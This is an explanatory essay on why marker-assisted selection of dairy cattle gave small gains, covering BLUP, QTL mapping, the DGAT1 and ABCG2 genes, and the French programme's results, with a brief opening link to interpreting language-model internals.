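# Why selecting livestock on a few mapped genes disappointed, why genome-wide prediction worked, and what this suggests for reading AI internals

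## What was marker-assisted selection meant to do for breeders?

In marker-assisted selection, breeders choose which livestock or crop plants to breed from partly by testing their DNA at or near a few places that affect a useful trait. Animal breeders worked on it through the 1990s and early 2000s, and dairy cattle were a leading case. The gains were small for traits shaped by many genes, and from 2009 dairy breeders turned to genome-wide prediction, which estimates an animal's merit from thousands of DNA markers. Developers who try to read a language model's internal computations face a similar choice between using a few components they understand and fitting a predictor to all the components.

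Dairy breeders already had a selection system that worked well, and DNA tests had to improve on it.

### Choosing a bull without DNA tests

A bull gives no milk, so breeders have to judge him through his female relatives. They want to estimate his breeding value, the part of his genetic merit that he passes on. *The use of molecular genetics in the improvement of agricultural populations* (Dekkers and Hospital, 2002) defines it by the mean performance of an animal's progeny. A calf gets half its genes from each parent, so a bull's daughters inherit, on average, half his breeding value. If his breeding value is +600 kg of milk and he mates with average cows, his daughters should give about 300 kg more than the average cow.

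The additive genetic variance is the variance of breeding values across a population, and its square root, σ_A, is the genetic standard deviation. Additive variance includes the effects of gene variants that sum, but not effects that depend on particular combinations of variants, which break up when genes pass to offspring. Heritability, h², is the additive genetic variance divided by the total variance in the measured trait. With a heritability of 0.25, three quarters of the variation among cows comes from feed, weather, illness, non-additive gene effects and chance.

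Breeders judge an estimated breeding value by its accuracy, which is the correlation between estimated and true values, or by its reliability, which is the accuracy squared.

Raw milk records are a poor guide to genetic merit. Herds are managed differently, and the daughters of different bulls are not spread evenly over them, as Weller points out in *Marker-assisted selection in dairy cattle*. A bull may look good only because good farmers bought his semen. Breeders corrected for this with best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), a statistical method that splits each record into a herd-year-season effect, a breeding value, and a remainder. BLUP treats breeding values as draws from a distribution with a known variance, correlated between relatives according to the pedigree, and estimates all the effects together. From the late 1980s the usual version, the animal model, gave an estimate for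 every animal in the pedigree, including bulls and calves with no records of their own.

BLUP also pulls an estimate towards the average when there is little information behind it. In the simplest case, a bull with n daughters by unrelated cows and a trait with a heritability of 0.25, the estimate is

breeding value = 2 × n/(n + 15) × (daughters' average superiority)

and n/(n + 15) is its reliability. (The 15 is (4 − h²)/h².) Suppose the daughters average 200 kg above their contemporaries. With ten daughters the bull's estimated breeding value is 160 kg, at a reliability of 0.40. With a hundred daughters it is about 348 kg, at a reliability of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.93.

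The progeny test takes years because a bull's hundred or so daughters must grow up and give milk before breeders can judge him. Weller describes how Israeli Holstein breeders ran the test in a population of about 120,000 cows. Each year they mated about 300 elite cows to a few of the best local and foreign bulls, which gave them about 50 young bulls to test. When each bull reached sexual maturity at one year old, they collected about 1,000 semen samples from him. They inseminated some 30,000 cows with semen from the 50 bulls and got about 5,000 daughters, or 100 per bull. The bulls were about two when these daughters were born and nearly four when the daughters calved and began to give milk. At the end of that first lactation, when the bulls were about five, the breeders kept four or five of the 50 and culled the rest.

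### What sets the pace of improvement

Four quantities determine how fast selection improves a population:

response per year = i × r × σ_A / L

Here r is the accuracy, and i is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen animals stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations of the estimates. L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when the offspring that will replace them are born.

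With the Israeli numbers, keeping five bulls out of 50 gives a selection intensity of about 1.75. The accuracy with 100 daughters is 0.93 if heritability is 0.25. The generation interval is about six years, because a five-year-old bull's next calves arrive nine months later. The response is then 1.75 × 0.93 / 6, or 0.27 genetic standard deviations a year. That figure would hold only if breeders selected cows as strictly as bulls, which they cannot do because farmers need 70 to 80 percent of healthy heifer calves just to replace the cows that leave the herd. If selection among cows contributes nothing and cows have the same generation interval, the response halves to about 0.14. The studies that Weller cites put the real rate at 0.1 to 0.2, a range that includes this rough estimate.

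The example also shows how waiting slows genetic progress. A bull chosen at birth and used at one year old could have calves before he was two. That would cut L from six years to two, and the yearly response would not fall unless accuracy dropped below 0.31, provided that breeders could still rank the young bulls and keep the best tenth. In 1983, Nicholas and Smith proposed a similar scheme that needed no DNA test. Breeders would keep a nucleus of several hundred animals, choose bulls on the records of their dams and sisters, and use embryo transfer to get more calves from the best cows. The bulls' estimated breeding values would be less reliable but available sooner. According to Weller, no country gave up its progeny test for such a scheme.

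### What a pedigree leaves out

A calf's breeding value is half its sire's, plus half its dam's, plus a deviation that depends on which half of each parent's genes it happened to inherit. In a population without inbreeding, this deviation accounts for half of the additive genetic variance. A breeder who knew both parents' breeding values perfectly could therefore predict a newborn calf's breeding value with a reliability of at most 0.5, or an accuracy of 0.71.

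Even that accuracy is less useful than it looks. A breeder with only a pedigree must give full brothers identical estimates at birth, although their true breeding values vary with a standard deviation of 0.71 σ_A. The whole batch of young bulls presents the same problem to a lesser degree, because they all come from a handful of top sires and a small set of elite cows. Their parental averages lie close together, and much of the difference between a good young bull and a mediocre one comes from which of its parents' genes each happened to inherit. Before DNA tests, breeders could assess that difference only from the milk records of a bull's daughters.

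A DNA test shows part of what a calf inherited on the day it is born. Full siblings share half their gene variants on average, but at any one place in the genome they may share both variants, one or neither (Dekkers and van der Werf, *Strategies, limitations and opportunities for marker-assisted selection in livestock*). If a sire carries one good and one poor variant of a gene for milk yield, a test can identify the sons that inherited the good one.

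### Markers and the genes near them

A genetic marker is a place in the DNA where animals differ in a way that a laboratory can test, whether or not the difference affects the trait. A quantitative trait locus (QTL) is a region of the genome where variation affects a measurable trait. Milk yield is polygenic, meaning that many genes affect it, most of them only slightly, so a single QTL accounts for only part of the genetic variation.

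For most QTL, breeders did not know the DNA change responsible and had to rely on a nearby marker. Suppose the marker has variants M and m, and the QTL has a good variant Q and a poor variant q, so each chromosome carries MQ, Mq, mQ or mq. If half of the chromosomes in a population carry M, 40 percent carry Q, and the variants combine at random, then 20 percent carry MQ, and a chromosome with M is no more likely to carry Q than one with m. Geneticists call this linkage equilibrium. If instead 35 percent of chromosomes carry MQ, a chromosome with M has a 70 percent chance of carrying Q, and one with m has only a 10 percent chance. This is linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of particular variants at neighbouring places to occur together. Every marker test that does not detect the causal change directly depends on it.

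Linkage disequilibrium decays over generations because paired chromosomes exchange segments when an animal makes sperm or eggs, and this recombination can separate M from Q. If recombination occurs between the two locations in a fraction c of sperm or eggs, the disequilibrium is multiplied by (1 − c) each generation. After ten generations, about 90 percent remains if c = 0.01, but only about 35 percent if c = 0.1. In a population that has been closed for many generations, a marker at some distance from a QTL will usually be in equilibrium with it.

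Within a single family the association survives even at such distances, because only one round of recombination separates a sire from his offspring. But the marker variant that goes with higher yield can differ between families. Suppose two bulls both carry M, m, Q and q, with c = 0.1, and a daughter who inherits Q rather than q gives 100 kg more milk. The first bull has M and Q on one chromosome and m and q on the other, written MQ/mq. Of his daughters that inherit M, 90 percent also inherit Q, so the M daughters give on average 80 kg more than their m half-sisters. The second bull is Mq/mQ, and his M daughters give on average 80 kg less. The arrangement of variants on a parent's two chromosomes is called the linkage phase, and a marker test on these bulls does not reveal it. Bulls of the types MQ/mQ and Mq/mq pass the same QTL variant to all their daughters, so the marker makes no difference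 in those families. If a breeder pooled all four kinds of family, the effects would cancel.

Dekkers and van der Werf sort markers by how far a breeder can rely on them across families. Direct markers identify the causal DNA change, so they work in any animal without a pedigree. Markers in population-wide disequilibrium are so close to the QTL that the same marker variant tends to accompany the good QTL variant in every family, and breeders can use them almost like direct markers. The remaining markers are in equilibrium with the QTL across the population and are informative only within a family. A breeder needs DNA tests and trait records on relatives to learn which variant of such a marker accompanies the good QTL variant in each family, and the relatives must be close ones if the marker is some distance from the QTL. Dekkers and van der Werf judge these markers much less attractive for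 breeding programmes. These markers were also the easiest to find, because a sparse set spread over the genome was enough to detect a QTL in large families of half-siblings.

### From blood groups to a selection index

The idea is older than DNA testing. Blood groups are also inherited markers, and in 1961 Neimann-Sørensen and Robertson published a study of cattle blood groups that Weller counts as the first large experiment in detecting QTL in dairy cattle. *Blood Groups and Polymorphic Proteins in Cattle and Swine* (Larsen, 1971) reviewed the work of that decade. Several studies had linked certain variants of the cattle B blood group to milk and butterfat production, but the effects were small, and blood groups had not succeeded as a selection tool. Their practical use was checking parentage. Larsen still expected a search for linked genes to do better as laboratories added more markers.

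His review also reported a 1967 argument by Smith that held up well. A marker can add a good deal when heritability is low or when breeders must judge an animal by its relatives, but it adds little when heritability is high and ordinary selection works. In that case, the trait record already contains most of the information the marker would provide.

DNA technology then supplied far more markers than blood typing could. By 1990 Goddard, in *Mapping genes for quantitative traits using linkage disequilibrium*, could describe two uses for a marker linked to a QTL: selection now, and perhaps in time the isolation of the gene itself. In the same year Lande and Thompson (1990), in *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits*, gave the approach its standard theory. Since the markers would capture only some of the genes behind a trait, they combined marker information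 and trait records in a single index. Dekkers and Settar (2004), in *Long-term Selection with Known Quantitative Trait Loci*, put it in a form that is easy to read:

index = molecular score + h_p² × (trait record − molecular score)

The molecular score is the sum of the estimated effects of an animal's marker or QTL variants. The second term estimates the contribution of all the other genes from the remainder of the trait record, which has heritability h_p². The 1990 method fitted the trait to the markers by multiple regression and, as Gimelfarb and Lande (1994) stress in *Simulation of marker assisted selection in hybrid populations*, did not require mapping the QTL.

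If the markers explain a share p of the additive genetic variance, the response to selection on the index, relative to selection on the animal's own record alone, is

√( p/h² + (1 − p)²/(1 − p × h²) )

If markers explain a quarter of the genetic variance, the index improves the response to selection by 7 percent at a heritability of 0.5 and by 75 percent at 0.1, which illustrates Smith's argument. If the markers explain only 5 percent of the genetic variance, the gain at a heritability of 0.1 falls to about 19 percent. The case for marker-assisted selection therefore rested on finding loci that together accounted for a substantial share of it.

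The theory assumed that breeders knew these quantities without error. Conditions were most favourable in a cross between selected lines, because crossing creates disequilibrium over long stretches of chromosome. Lande and Thompson found that breeders using such a cross would need to score a few hundred markers on a few hundred to a few thousand individuals at the start. Dairy breeders in developed countries select within an existing breed, where many markers are informative only within families. An extension of BLUP that Fernando and Grossman published in 1989 was more useful to them. It uses the markers to follow QTL variants from parent to offspring and adds the variants' effects to the usual breeding value.

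### The traits that looked most promising

Markers could help mainly with animals that had no informative records yet. They added almost nothing for a bull with a completed progeny test, because his daughters' average behaves like a trait with a heritability of about 0.87. At that level, markers that explain a quarter of the genetic variance raise the response to selection by only 0.3 percent.

Breeders wanted marker-assisted selection for traits that they cannot measure on the animal they want to select, or cannot measure in time. Milk yield can be measured only in females, and only after calving. Breeders learn the length of an animal's productive life only when it ends. Measuring meat quality directly requires slaughtering the animal, so breeders have to rely on measurements from its relatives. A DNA test can be done at birth on an animal of either sex, without slaughtering it.

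Dairy cattle seemed close to an ideal species on these grounds. Weller lists their long generation interval, the high value of each animal, the low fertility of cows, and the appearance of nearly all the economic traits only in females. The attempt also made economic sense because each year's genetic gain carries over to every later generation. For the United States, with about ten million cows and a yearly genetic gain of about 100 kg of milk per cow, he calculates that a technique that sped up this gain by a tenth would pay for itself if it cost less than about US$32 million a year, assuming a 20-year horizon and an 8 percent discount rate.

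The most cautious way to use markers kept the progeny test. Kashi, Hallerman and Soller proposed in 1990 that breeders use markers to decide which young bulls to progeny-test, choosing those that had inherited the better QTL variants. Breeders could then choose between full brothers with identical pedigree estimates. For this to work, they had to know which loci mattered and which variant each sire had passed on.

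## How were the loci found, and how well were they known?

The progeny tests that breeders hoped to shorten also provided the data they needed to search for QTL. In the largest dairy populations, a few popular bulls each had dozens of progeny-tested sons. In 1990 Weller, Kashi and Soller compared ways to search these families for QTL and showed how to do it with relatively few DNA tests.

### Sorting a bull's sons by what they inherited

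The granddaughter design begins with a bull, the grandsire, that carries two variants of a marker, M and m. Geneticists test the DNA of his progeny-tested sons and sort them by the variant each got from him. They usually have to leave out Mm sons, because either variant could have come from the dam. They then compare the average milk records of the M sons' daughters with those of the m sons' daughters. These granddaughters need no DNA test. If the grandsire also carries a good and a poor variant of a QTL near the marker, most M sons will have inherited one and most m sons the other, so the two averages will differ. If both his copies of the QTL are the same, any difference between the averages is due to chance.

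In the earlier example, a cow that inherits Q rather than q at the QTL gives 100 kg more milk. A son that received Q from the grandsire passes it to half his daughters, which raises their average yield by 50 kg. If marker and QTL recombine in 10 percent of sperm, the difference in daughter average between M and m sons shrinks to 40 kg. In the simpler daughter design, geneticists test the DNA of one bull's daughters and compare the daughters' own milk records, so the difference between M and m daughters is 80 kg.

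The granddaughter design still does better, because an average over 100 daughters is much less noisy than one cow's record. Suppose milk records have a standard deviation of 1,000 kg after correction for herd and season, and a heritability of 0.25. The records of one bull's daughters then have a standard deviation of about 970 kg, while the daughter averages of his sons have a standard deviation of only about 240 kg. The granddaughter design halves the difference to be detected but cuts the noise to a quarter, so geneticists need about a quarter as many DNA tests. This agrees with Weller's estimate of up to a fourfold advantage in statistical power per animal tested.

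Even so, a QTL of this size is hard to detect. With 200 sons in each group, the 40 kg difference has a standard error of 24 kg, so it would fail an ordinary 5 percent significance test more often than not. If Q and q are equally common, the QTL accounts for 2 percent of the additive genetic variance.

No bull family in a typical study was that large, so geneticists combined families. They could not pool the sons as if they were one family, because linkage phase differs between grandsires. The usual method, which Knott, Elsen and Haley published in 1996, assumes that the QTL has the same position in every family but estimates its effect in each family separately. *Genetic support for a quantitative trait nucleotide in the ABCG2 gene* (Olsen, Nilsen and colleagues, 2007) used 18 families of Norwegian Red cattle, each with 24 to 69 sons, for a total of 716 sons and about 507,000 granddaughters.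 Only two of the 18 grandsires carried both variants of the QTL under study, so sons in the other 16 families could not help to measure its effect.

### The first scan of the cattle genome

Georges, Nielsen and colleagues (1995) made the first large search of this kind in *Mapping Quantitative Trait Loci Controlling Milk Production in Dairy Cattle*. They tested 1,518 bulls whose evaluations were based on the milk records of more than 150,000 daughters. Their 159 markers covered about two thirds of the genome. The markers were microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between animals.

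Georges and colleagues found strong evidence for a QTL affecting milk production on each of chromosomes 1, 6, 9, 10 and 20. They required a LOD score of at least 3, meaning the data were at least 1,000 times as likely under the best-fitting QTL as under no QTL. The result encouraged breeders because decades of selection for milk might already have made the good variants of large QTL universal. They concluded that loci with considerable effects still varied in highly selected herds, and that marker-assisted selection could use them.

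Pig and poultry geneticists could instead cross very different breeds, such as wild boar with Large White pigs, and search the second generation for QTL, which requires only a sparse set of markers. QTL found this way differ between the two breeds but don't necessarily vary within a commercial line.

### A third of a chromosome

A significant result told breeders that a chromosome carried a QTL, but gave only a rough idea of where. Weller and Soller calculated in 2004 that the 95 percent confidence interval for its position in these designs is

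interval = 3073 / (d² × N) percent recombination

Here N is the number of animals tested, and d is the effect of replacing one QTL variant with the other. In a granddaughter design, d is in standard deviations of the bulls' evaluations. For d = 0.5 and N = 400, the interval is 31 percent recombination, or about 35 centimorgans (cM). A centimorgan is the distance over which recombination separates two places in about 1 percent of sperm or eggs. (Over longer distances the two numbers diverge, because a second exchange can undo the first.)

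The cattle genome is about 3,000 cM long. If cattle have about as many genes as humans, each centimorgan holds around eight. A 35 cM interval covers about a third of an average chromosome and, at that density, contains roughly 280 genes. Blasco and Toro (2014), in *A short critical history of the application of genomics to animal breeding*, give similar ranges for livestock QTL studies in general, 20 to 40 cM and 200 to 400 genes.

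Effect size matters most in this formula because d is squared. With d = 0.25 and 400 sons, the interval is 123 percent. Even genes on different chromosomes recombine only 50 percent of the time, so geneticists could not tell where on its chromosome the QTL lay. To narrow the interval for d = 0.5 to 1 percent, they would need about 12,300 progeny-tested sons, eight times as many bulls as Georges and colleagues tested. More markers do not help once the map is reasonably full, because each son reflects only one round of recombination in his sire.

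Some published intervals were also too narrow. Many geneticists defined the interval as the region around the peak where the LOD score stayed within a fixed distance of its maximum. Several later studies found that this method seriously understates the uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data, tends to overstate it.

Breeders could still follow a QTL within a family when they knew its position only this roughly, but they needed a much more precise position for a test that worked across families.

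### Which findings held up

A genome scan involves so many tests that some produce false positives by chance. Testing 159 markers against the five usual milk traits (yields of milk, fat and protein, and the percentages of fat and protein) requires 795 tests, and more if families are analyzed separately. At the 5 percent level, about 40 of the 795 would appear significant even if there were no QTL. Geneticists therefore set stricter thresholds, though Weller considered none of the usual corrections fully satisfactory and preferred to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

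By the mid-2000s geneticists had used the granddaughter design to scan Holsteins in six countries and several other breeds. Weller counts significant effects on all 29 autosomes (non-sex chromosomes), but most appeared in only one study. In 2004 Khatkar and colleagues did a meta-analysis of most of the scans and found significant effects across studies on chromosomes 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 14 and 20. These include all five from the 1995 scan, although the meta-analysis probably included that scan's data.

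Many of the unrepeated effects may have been false. But a second scan could easily miss a real QTL if few of its grandsires carried both variants, so one failure to repeat a finding is weak evidence against it. Breeders could be fairly confident about a few chromosome regions but had little basis for judging the rest. The reported effect sizes were also uncertain and tended to be too large, because geneticists mainly reported effects that passed the threshold.

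### From a region to a gene: DGAT1

Most groups used the candidate-gene approach to get from a region to a gene. They picked a gene whose known function was relevant to the trait, looked for variants in its DNA sequence, and tested whether animals with different variants differed in the trait. Some groups picked the gene from physiology alone, while others chose among the genes in a mapped region.

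The approach is weak because of linkage disequilibrium, which Farnir and colleagues found to be substantial in Dutch Holsteins over distances of 5 cM, typically a span of about 40 genes. A variant in a plausible gene can therefore be strongly associated with milk yield without affecting it, if the causal variant is nearby. Strict proof would require, for example, restoring the trait in a genetically modified animal, which was not practical in dairy cattle. In 2001 Mackay argued that geneticists would have to rely on several pieces of evidence for the same gene, none of them convincing alone.

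The most persuasive of these was concordance. In a granddaughter design, geneticists can work out which grandsires carry two different variants of the QTL. If a DNA difference is the cause, all of those grandsires must carry both forms of it, and the same form must always accompany the higher trait value. Grandsires with two identical QTL variants must carry two copies of the same form.

The gene *DGAT1* passed this test. In 1998 Ron and colleagues detected a QTL near one end of chromosome 14 that affected fat yield and the percentages of fat and protein in milk. Because its effect was so large, further work could narrow the region to about 10 cM. *DGAT1* was an obvious candidate because it codes for the enzyme that carries out the last step in making triglycerides, the main component of milk fat, and mice without a working copy produce no milk. In 2002 Grisart and colleagues and Winter and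 colleagues independently identified the same difference in the gene, which puts either lysine or alanine at one position in the enzyme. Cows with the lysine form produce fattier milk but less of it. Concordance was complete in three dairy breeds.

A laboratory experiment later supported the genetic evidence by testing the variant itself. Researchers produced both forms of the enzyme in insect cells, and the lysine form made 1.5 times as much triglyceride (Johnsson and Jungnickel, 2021, *Evidence for and localization of proposed causative variants in cattle and pig genomes*). Concordance alone could have arisen from a nearby variant.

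Other scans also found this region. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Genome Wide Association Studies for Milk Production Traits in Chinese Holstein Population*, tested about 40,000 single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), markers at which animals differ by one DNA letter, in 1,815 cows. The SNP most strongly associated with milk yield lay 160 letters from *DGAT1*. But 14 of the 20 SNPs significantly associated with milk yield across the genome lay within the first four million letters of chromosome 14. Most of them probably reflect the effect of *DGAT1*, but a geneticist with only the associations could have argued for several genes in that stretch. The *DGAT1* difference may also explain only part of the region's effect, as studies that Weller cites found.

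### Two candidates on chromosome 6

The QTL that Georges and colleagues found on chromosome 6 affects the percentages of protein and fat in milk. Geneticists in several countries found it again and eventually narrowed it to a region of 420,000 DNA letters containing six genes. In 2005, two groups named different genes. Schnabel and colleagues proposed a deletion near the start of the gene for osteopontin, a protein needed for normal mammary gland development in rodents. Cohen-Zinder and colleagues proposed a change of one amino acid in *ABCG2*, which codes for a protein that transports substances into milk.

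Both groups could point to a plausible function for their gene, and both reported concordance, Schnabel's in eight bulls and Cohen-Zinder's in 18. A third gene in the interval, *PKD2*, was also a reasonable candidate because it helps to regulate calcium, which affects how much water enters the milk. Half the genes in the region had functions that fit the trait, so function could not show which gene was responsible.

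Olsen and colleagues compared the two proposals in a different breed, using 91 SNPs in and around the region. Including the *ABCG2* variant in the statistical model removed all sign of a QTL, but including the osteopontin deletion instead left the signal almost unchanged. The two grandsires that carried both forms of the QTL were also the only two that carried both forms of the *ABCG2* variant. The osteopontin deletion appeared in two further families where the QTL did not vary, and it had no substantial effect without the *ABCG2* variant. The two variants often occur together, which would explain why osteopontin had looked convincing in the earlier data.

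This is strong evidence against osteopontin but somewhat weaker evidence for *ABCG2*. Olsen and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0018 that the match among their grandsires arose by chance. However, the two key bulls were half-brothers and shared a six-million-letter stretch of chromosome containing the *ABCG2* variant. An untested variant found only on that stretch would have matched just as well, and Olsen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. The best support for *ABCG2* is that the variant had similar effects on protein and fat percentage in Norwegian Red cattle and in Holsteins.

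The same Norwegian group, who were experienced geneticists, had examined the *ABCG2* variant in an earlier study and rejected it, even though they had already narrowed the search for one of the largest milk QTL to six genes. They later attributed the error to the earlier study's sparser marker map, which had probably led them to reconstruct some of the animals' chromosomes incorrectly.

### How many genes were proven

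The case for the growth hormone receptor gene, *GHR*, was less complete. Many studies had found a QTL for milk traits near the middle of chromosome 20, and in 2003 Blott and colleagues attributed it to an amino acid change in the receptor. The receptor's role in lactation made this plausible, but some bulls that carried both forms of the QTL carried only one of the two amino acid variants. Weller concluded that the change might cause only part of the effect, or might have no effect and simply lie near the real cause.

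Later authors have been more confident. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SNV discovery and functional candidate gene identification for milk composition*, name *DGAT1*, *GHR* and *ABCG2* as the only genes validated as major genes for milk composition. New scans have confirmed the region on chromosome 20, but they do not resolve the problem with concordance. Johnsson and Jungnickel also cite no laboratory test of the *GHR* change.

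Even a well-proven gene was not useful in every breed. *Assessment of the genomic variation in a cattle population by re-sequencing* (2013) found that only 2 percent of the *DGAT1* copies in the Fleckvieh cattle it covered were the lysine form, and that the animals did not vary at the *ABCG2* site. The 2002 and 2005 discoveries would have done little to help a breeder choose among these animals.

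Reports of QTL accumulated much faster than proven genes. Jiang and colleagues counted 1,137 reported QTL for milk production by May 2010. By the end of 2018, the public cattle database listed 3,996 loci for milk yield, 17,677 for milk protein and 19,895 for milk fat, according to Lin and colleagues. Finer mapping took far larger samples than the first scans had used. For example, van den Berg, Xiang and colleagues (2020) combined data on 94,321 cattle from eight breeds in *Meta-analysis for milk fat and protein percentage using imputed sequence variant genotypes*.

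The gap was just as wide in pigs, despite the advantages of experimental crosses. Blasco and Toro count 9,862 reported QTL for 653 pig traits, but fewer than a dozen firmly established causal mutations. That is more than 800 reports per mutation, although some reports must concern the same QTL. Andersson and colleagues mapped the first QTL reported in livestock, *FAT1* on pig chromosome 4, in 1994. Twenty years later, geneticists still did not know which mutation was responsible.

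## What did the livestock programmes do, and what did they gain?

The forecasts for dairy cattle were modest. Weller found that most theoretical studies expected marker-assisted selection to raise the rate of genetic gain by 5 to 20 percent over ordinary selection. Dekkers and van der Werf estimated the extra gain in conventional breeding programmes at up to perhaps 10 percent, unless profit depended mainly on traits that are hard to measure.

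### What the forecasts assumed

The genetic gain from markers depended on the stage at which breeders used them. In 1992 Meuwissen and van Arendonk considered markers that explained a quarter of the genetic variance. Using them to refine the evaluations of progeny-tested bulls raised genetic gain by only 5 percent, because 50 to 100 daughters already give an accurate evaluation. In nucleus schemes, which have no progeny test, the same markers raised genetic gain by 22 to 26 percent.

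In 1999, Spelman, Garrick and van Arendonk explored the limits of the idea by varying the share of genetic variance explained by known QTL from zero to 100 percent. They assumed that breeders knew every genotyped bull's QTL variants and their effects without error. With a standard progeny test, the genetic gain rose by less than 25 percent even when the QTL explained all the variance. If breeders also used young bulls widely before any daughters had milk records, the gain could reach 2.2 times the standard scheme's. Some of that increase came from using bulls earlier, which raised the gain by 9 percent even without markers.

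The large forecasts therefore applied to breeders who would trust a DNA test enough to skip the progeny test. By 2007 Weller knew of marker-assisted dairy cattle programmes in only two countries, France and Germany. Breeders in both used markers to choose which young bulls to progeny-test, so their results should be compared with the modest forecasts.

Some single-trait forecasts were much higher. In a 1996 simulation, Meuwissen and Goddard found improvements of up to 64 percent, mostly for traits that breeders cannot measure early or on the living animal. Dekkers and van der Werf warned against applying such figures to a whole breeding programme. Breeders select for many traits at once, and a breeder who chooses bulls partly on markers for carcass quality can be less selective about growth. The two researchers expected markers mainly to shift progress towards the marked traits, with little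 increase in the total.

Markers could also be used to check parentage, which required no knowledge of QTL. Weller and colleagues tested 6,040 Israeli Holstein cows with 104 microsatellites and rejected the recorded father of 11.7 percent of them, mostly because of mistakes by inseminators. Israel and Weller simulated a programme with 10 percent incorrect paternity and found that checking the parentage of bull dams and of young bulls' test daughters raised genetic gain by 4.3 percent. That is close to the 5 percent forecast for adding QTL information to progeny-tested bulls, and Weller thought it the surest gain because it did not depend on correct QTL genotypes.

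### How the French programme worked

The French programme was the larger of the two. Between 1996 and 1999 INRA, the national agricultural research institute, and UNCEIA, the federation of breeding and insemination cooperatives, searched for QTL in dairy cattle. At the end of 2000 they began marker-assisted selection in the Holstein, Normande and Montbéliarde breeds. The cooperatives had a financial motive, according to *Mise en place d'une sélection assistée par marqueurs* (Fritz, Colleau and colleagues, 2003). The number of inseminations had fallen for ten years, and if markers could identify poor young bulls before progeny testing, the cooperatives could test fewer.

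The programme started with 37 microsatellite markers located around 14 chromosome regions, and had 43 markers by 2003. The regions for milk yield and composition were on chromosomes 3, 6, 7, 14, 19, 20, 21, 23 and 26. Those for mastitis resistance were on 2, 10, 15 and 23, and those for female fertility were on 1, 7, 10 and 21. The breeders did not know which genes were responsible, and treated the markers as informative only within families.

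A young bull's own DNA test was therefore useless without tests on his relatives. The genotyping laboratory, LABOGENA, tested about 10,000 animals a year, nearly half of which already had records, such as older bulls, their daughters and the dams of candidates. The cooperatives shared the cost of these tests because they all needed them. The rest were young candidates, and each cooperative paid to test its own. It usually took six to eight weeks from sending a blood sample to receiving the animal's estimated breeding values.

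INRA calculated these values monthly with a version of Fernando and Grossman's extension of BLUP. A calf's estimate is half of each parent's polygenic component, which covers all unmarked genes, plus the estimated effects of the QTL variants it inherited.

Suppose there is a single QTL for milk yield, and the polygenic component is +400 kg for the sire and +200 kg for the dam. The sire's two QTL variants have effects of +80 kg and −40 kg, and each of the dam's has an effect of +10 kg. Two full brothers each get half of each parent's polygenic component, 300 kg in total, and 10 kg from the dam's QTL. If one inherits the sire's better variant and the other inherits the poorer one, their estimates are 390 kg and 270 kg. From the pedigree alone, both estimates would be 330 kg. A cooperative with only one place left in its progeny test could now choose between the brothers.

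The brothers would still differ at all the unmarked genes, and the estimates of 390 and 270 kg contain nothing about those differences.

### Early checks in France

The first internal results looked encouraging. Fritz and colleagues re-estimated the QTL effects from 609 Montbéliarde, 841 Normande and 2,996 Holstein bulls and confirmed the main QTL in all three breeds. On average, four or five QTL appeared to explain half of a trait's genetic variance, though estimates ranged from 25 to 60 percent across traits and breeds. The Holstein estimates were much more precise than the others.

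Then they tested the predictions on cows that nobody had selected. They calculated estimates for 625 Montbéliarde, 516 Normande and 917 Holstein cows as if the cows had no milk records, then compared the estimates with the actual records among daughters of the same sire. If the estimates were on the right scale, a cow predicted to give 100 kg more milk than her half-sister should give about 100 kg more on average. The actual difference was about 55 kg in Montbéliardes and Normandes, and 121 kg in Holsteins. Across the three breeds and four traits, the actual difference per unit of predicted difference was positive in all 12 cases but below one in 11, and averaged 0.65.

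Fritz and colleagues considered the results favourable but too imprecise to show whether the programme worked. The estimates also included a contribution from each cow's dam, so a positive coefficient did not prove that the markers added information beyond the pedigree. The researchers advised against shrinking the progeny-test batches until the evidence was clearer.

### What the French markers added

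Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation by simulation of the efficiency of the French marker-assisted selection program*, provided clearer evidence by comparing estimates of breeding value made with and without the markers. They kept the programme's real pedigree, marker genotypes and pattern of recorded animals, but simulated the breeding values and milk records. Because they knew each simulated animal's true breeding value, they could measure how well each kind of estimate predicted it in animals less than a year old.

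With the programme as it stood in April 2004, markers raised average reliability by 0.015 to 0.094, depending on which of the five milk traits was being predicted. With the 2006 data, the gain was 0.038 to 0.114. Guillaume and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new set of markers and more genotyped animals, whose number, according to Weller, had grown from 8,000 in 2001 to 50,000 in 2006. The markers helped most with the sons of bulls whose daughters had both DNA tests and milk records.

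These gains are small compared with the variance that the QTL were supposed to explain. Half of the total genetic variance is between full siblings. If the marked QTL accounted for half of that, and breeders could follow them and knew their effects perfectly, reliability would rise by at least 0.25. The largest gain for any trait in 2006 was less than half that, partly because breeders had to estimate the effects of QTL variants separately for each family, from limited numbers of relatives.

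If pedigree information alone gave a reliability of 0.30, the 2004 gains would have raised accuracy by about 2.5 to 15 percent and the 2006 gains by 6 to 17 percent. These percentages apply only to choosing young bulls for progeny testing. Breeders then selected among the bulls again using the test results, which were much more informative, so the effect on the whole programme must have been smaller. The simulation also took its QTL effects from the programme's own estimates, so it could show how well the system would work if those estimates were right, but could not test them.

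The same group soon tested its predictions on real bulls. In *Correlations of marker-assisted breeding values with progeny-test breeding values* (2008), Guillaume, Fritz and colleagues used only the information available in April 2004 to calculate breeding values for 899 young Holstein bulls, once with markers and once from the pedigree alone. By 2007 the bulls had daughters producing milk, so the researchers could correlate both sets of estimates with the daughters' average performance, corrected for herd and other environmental effects.

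For every trait, the marker-assisted estimates had a higher correlation with the later records than the pedigree estimates did, but the average improvement was only 0.043. The improvement ranged from 0.001 for protein yield to 0.103 for fat percentage. If the pedigree estimates had a correlation of 0.5, an improvement of 0.043 would have made the selection of young bulls about 9 percent more effective.

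The best result was for the trait with the large QTL at *DGAT1*, which lies on one of the chromosomes that had marked regions. For protein yield, the markers added almost no information to the pedigree.

This check probably understates the benefit a little. A bull's daughter average is an imperfect measure of his breeding value, and in the simulation this made the advantage of markers look smaller. The bulls also came from the programme's first years, and Guillaume and colleagues expected later ones to do better. This check is still the best evidence on what the French programme achieved, because it used real bulls and their later progeny tests.

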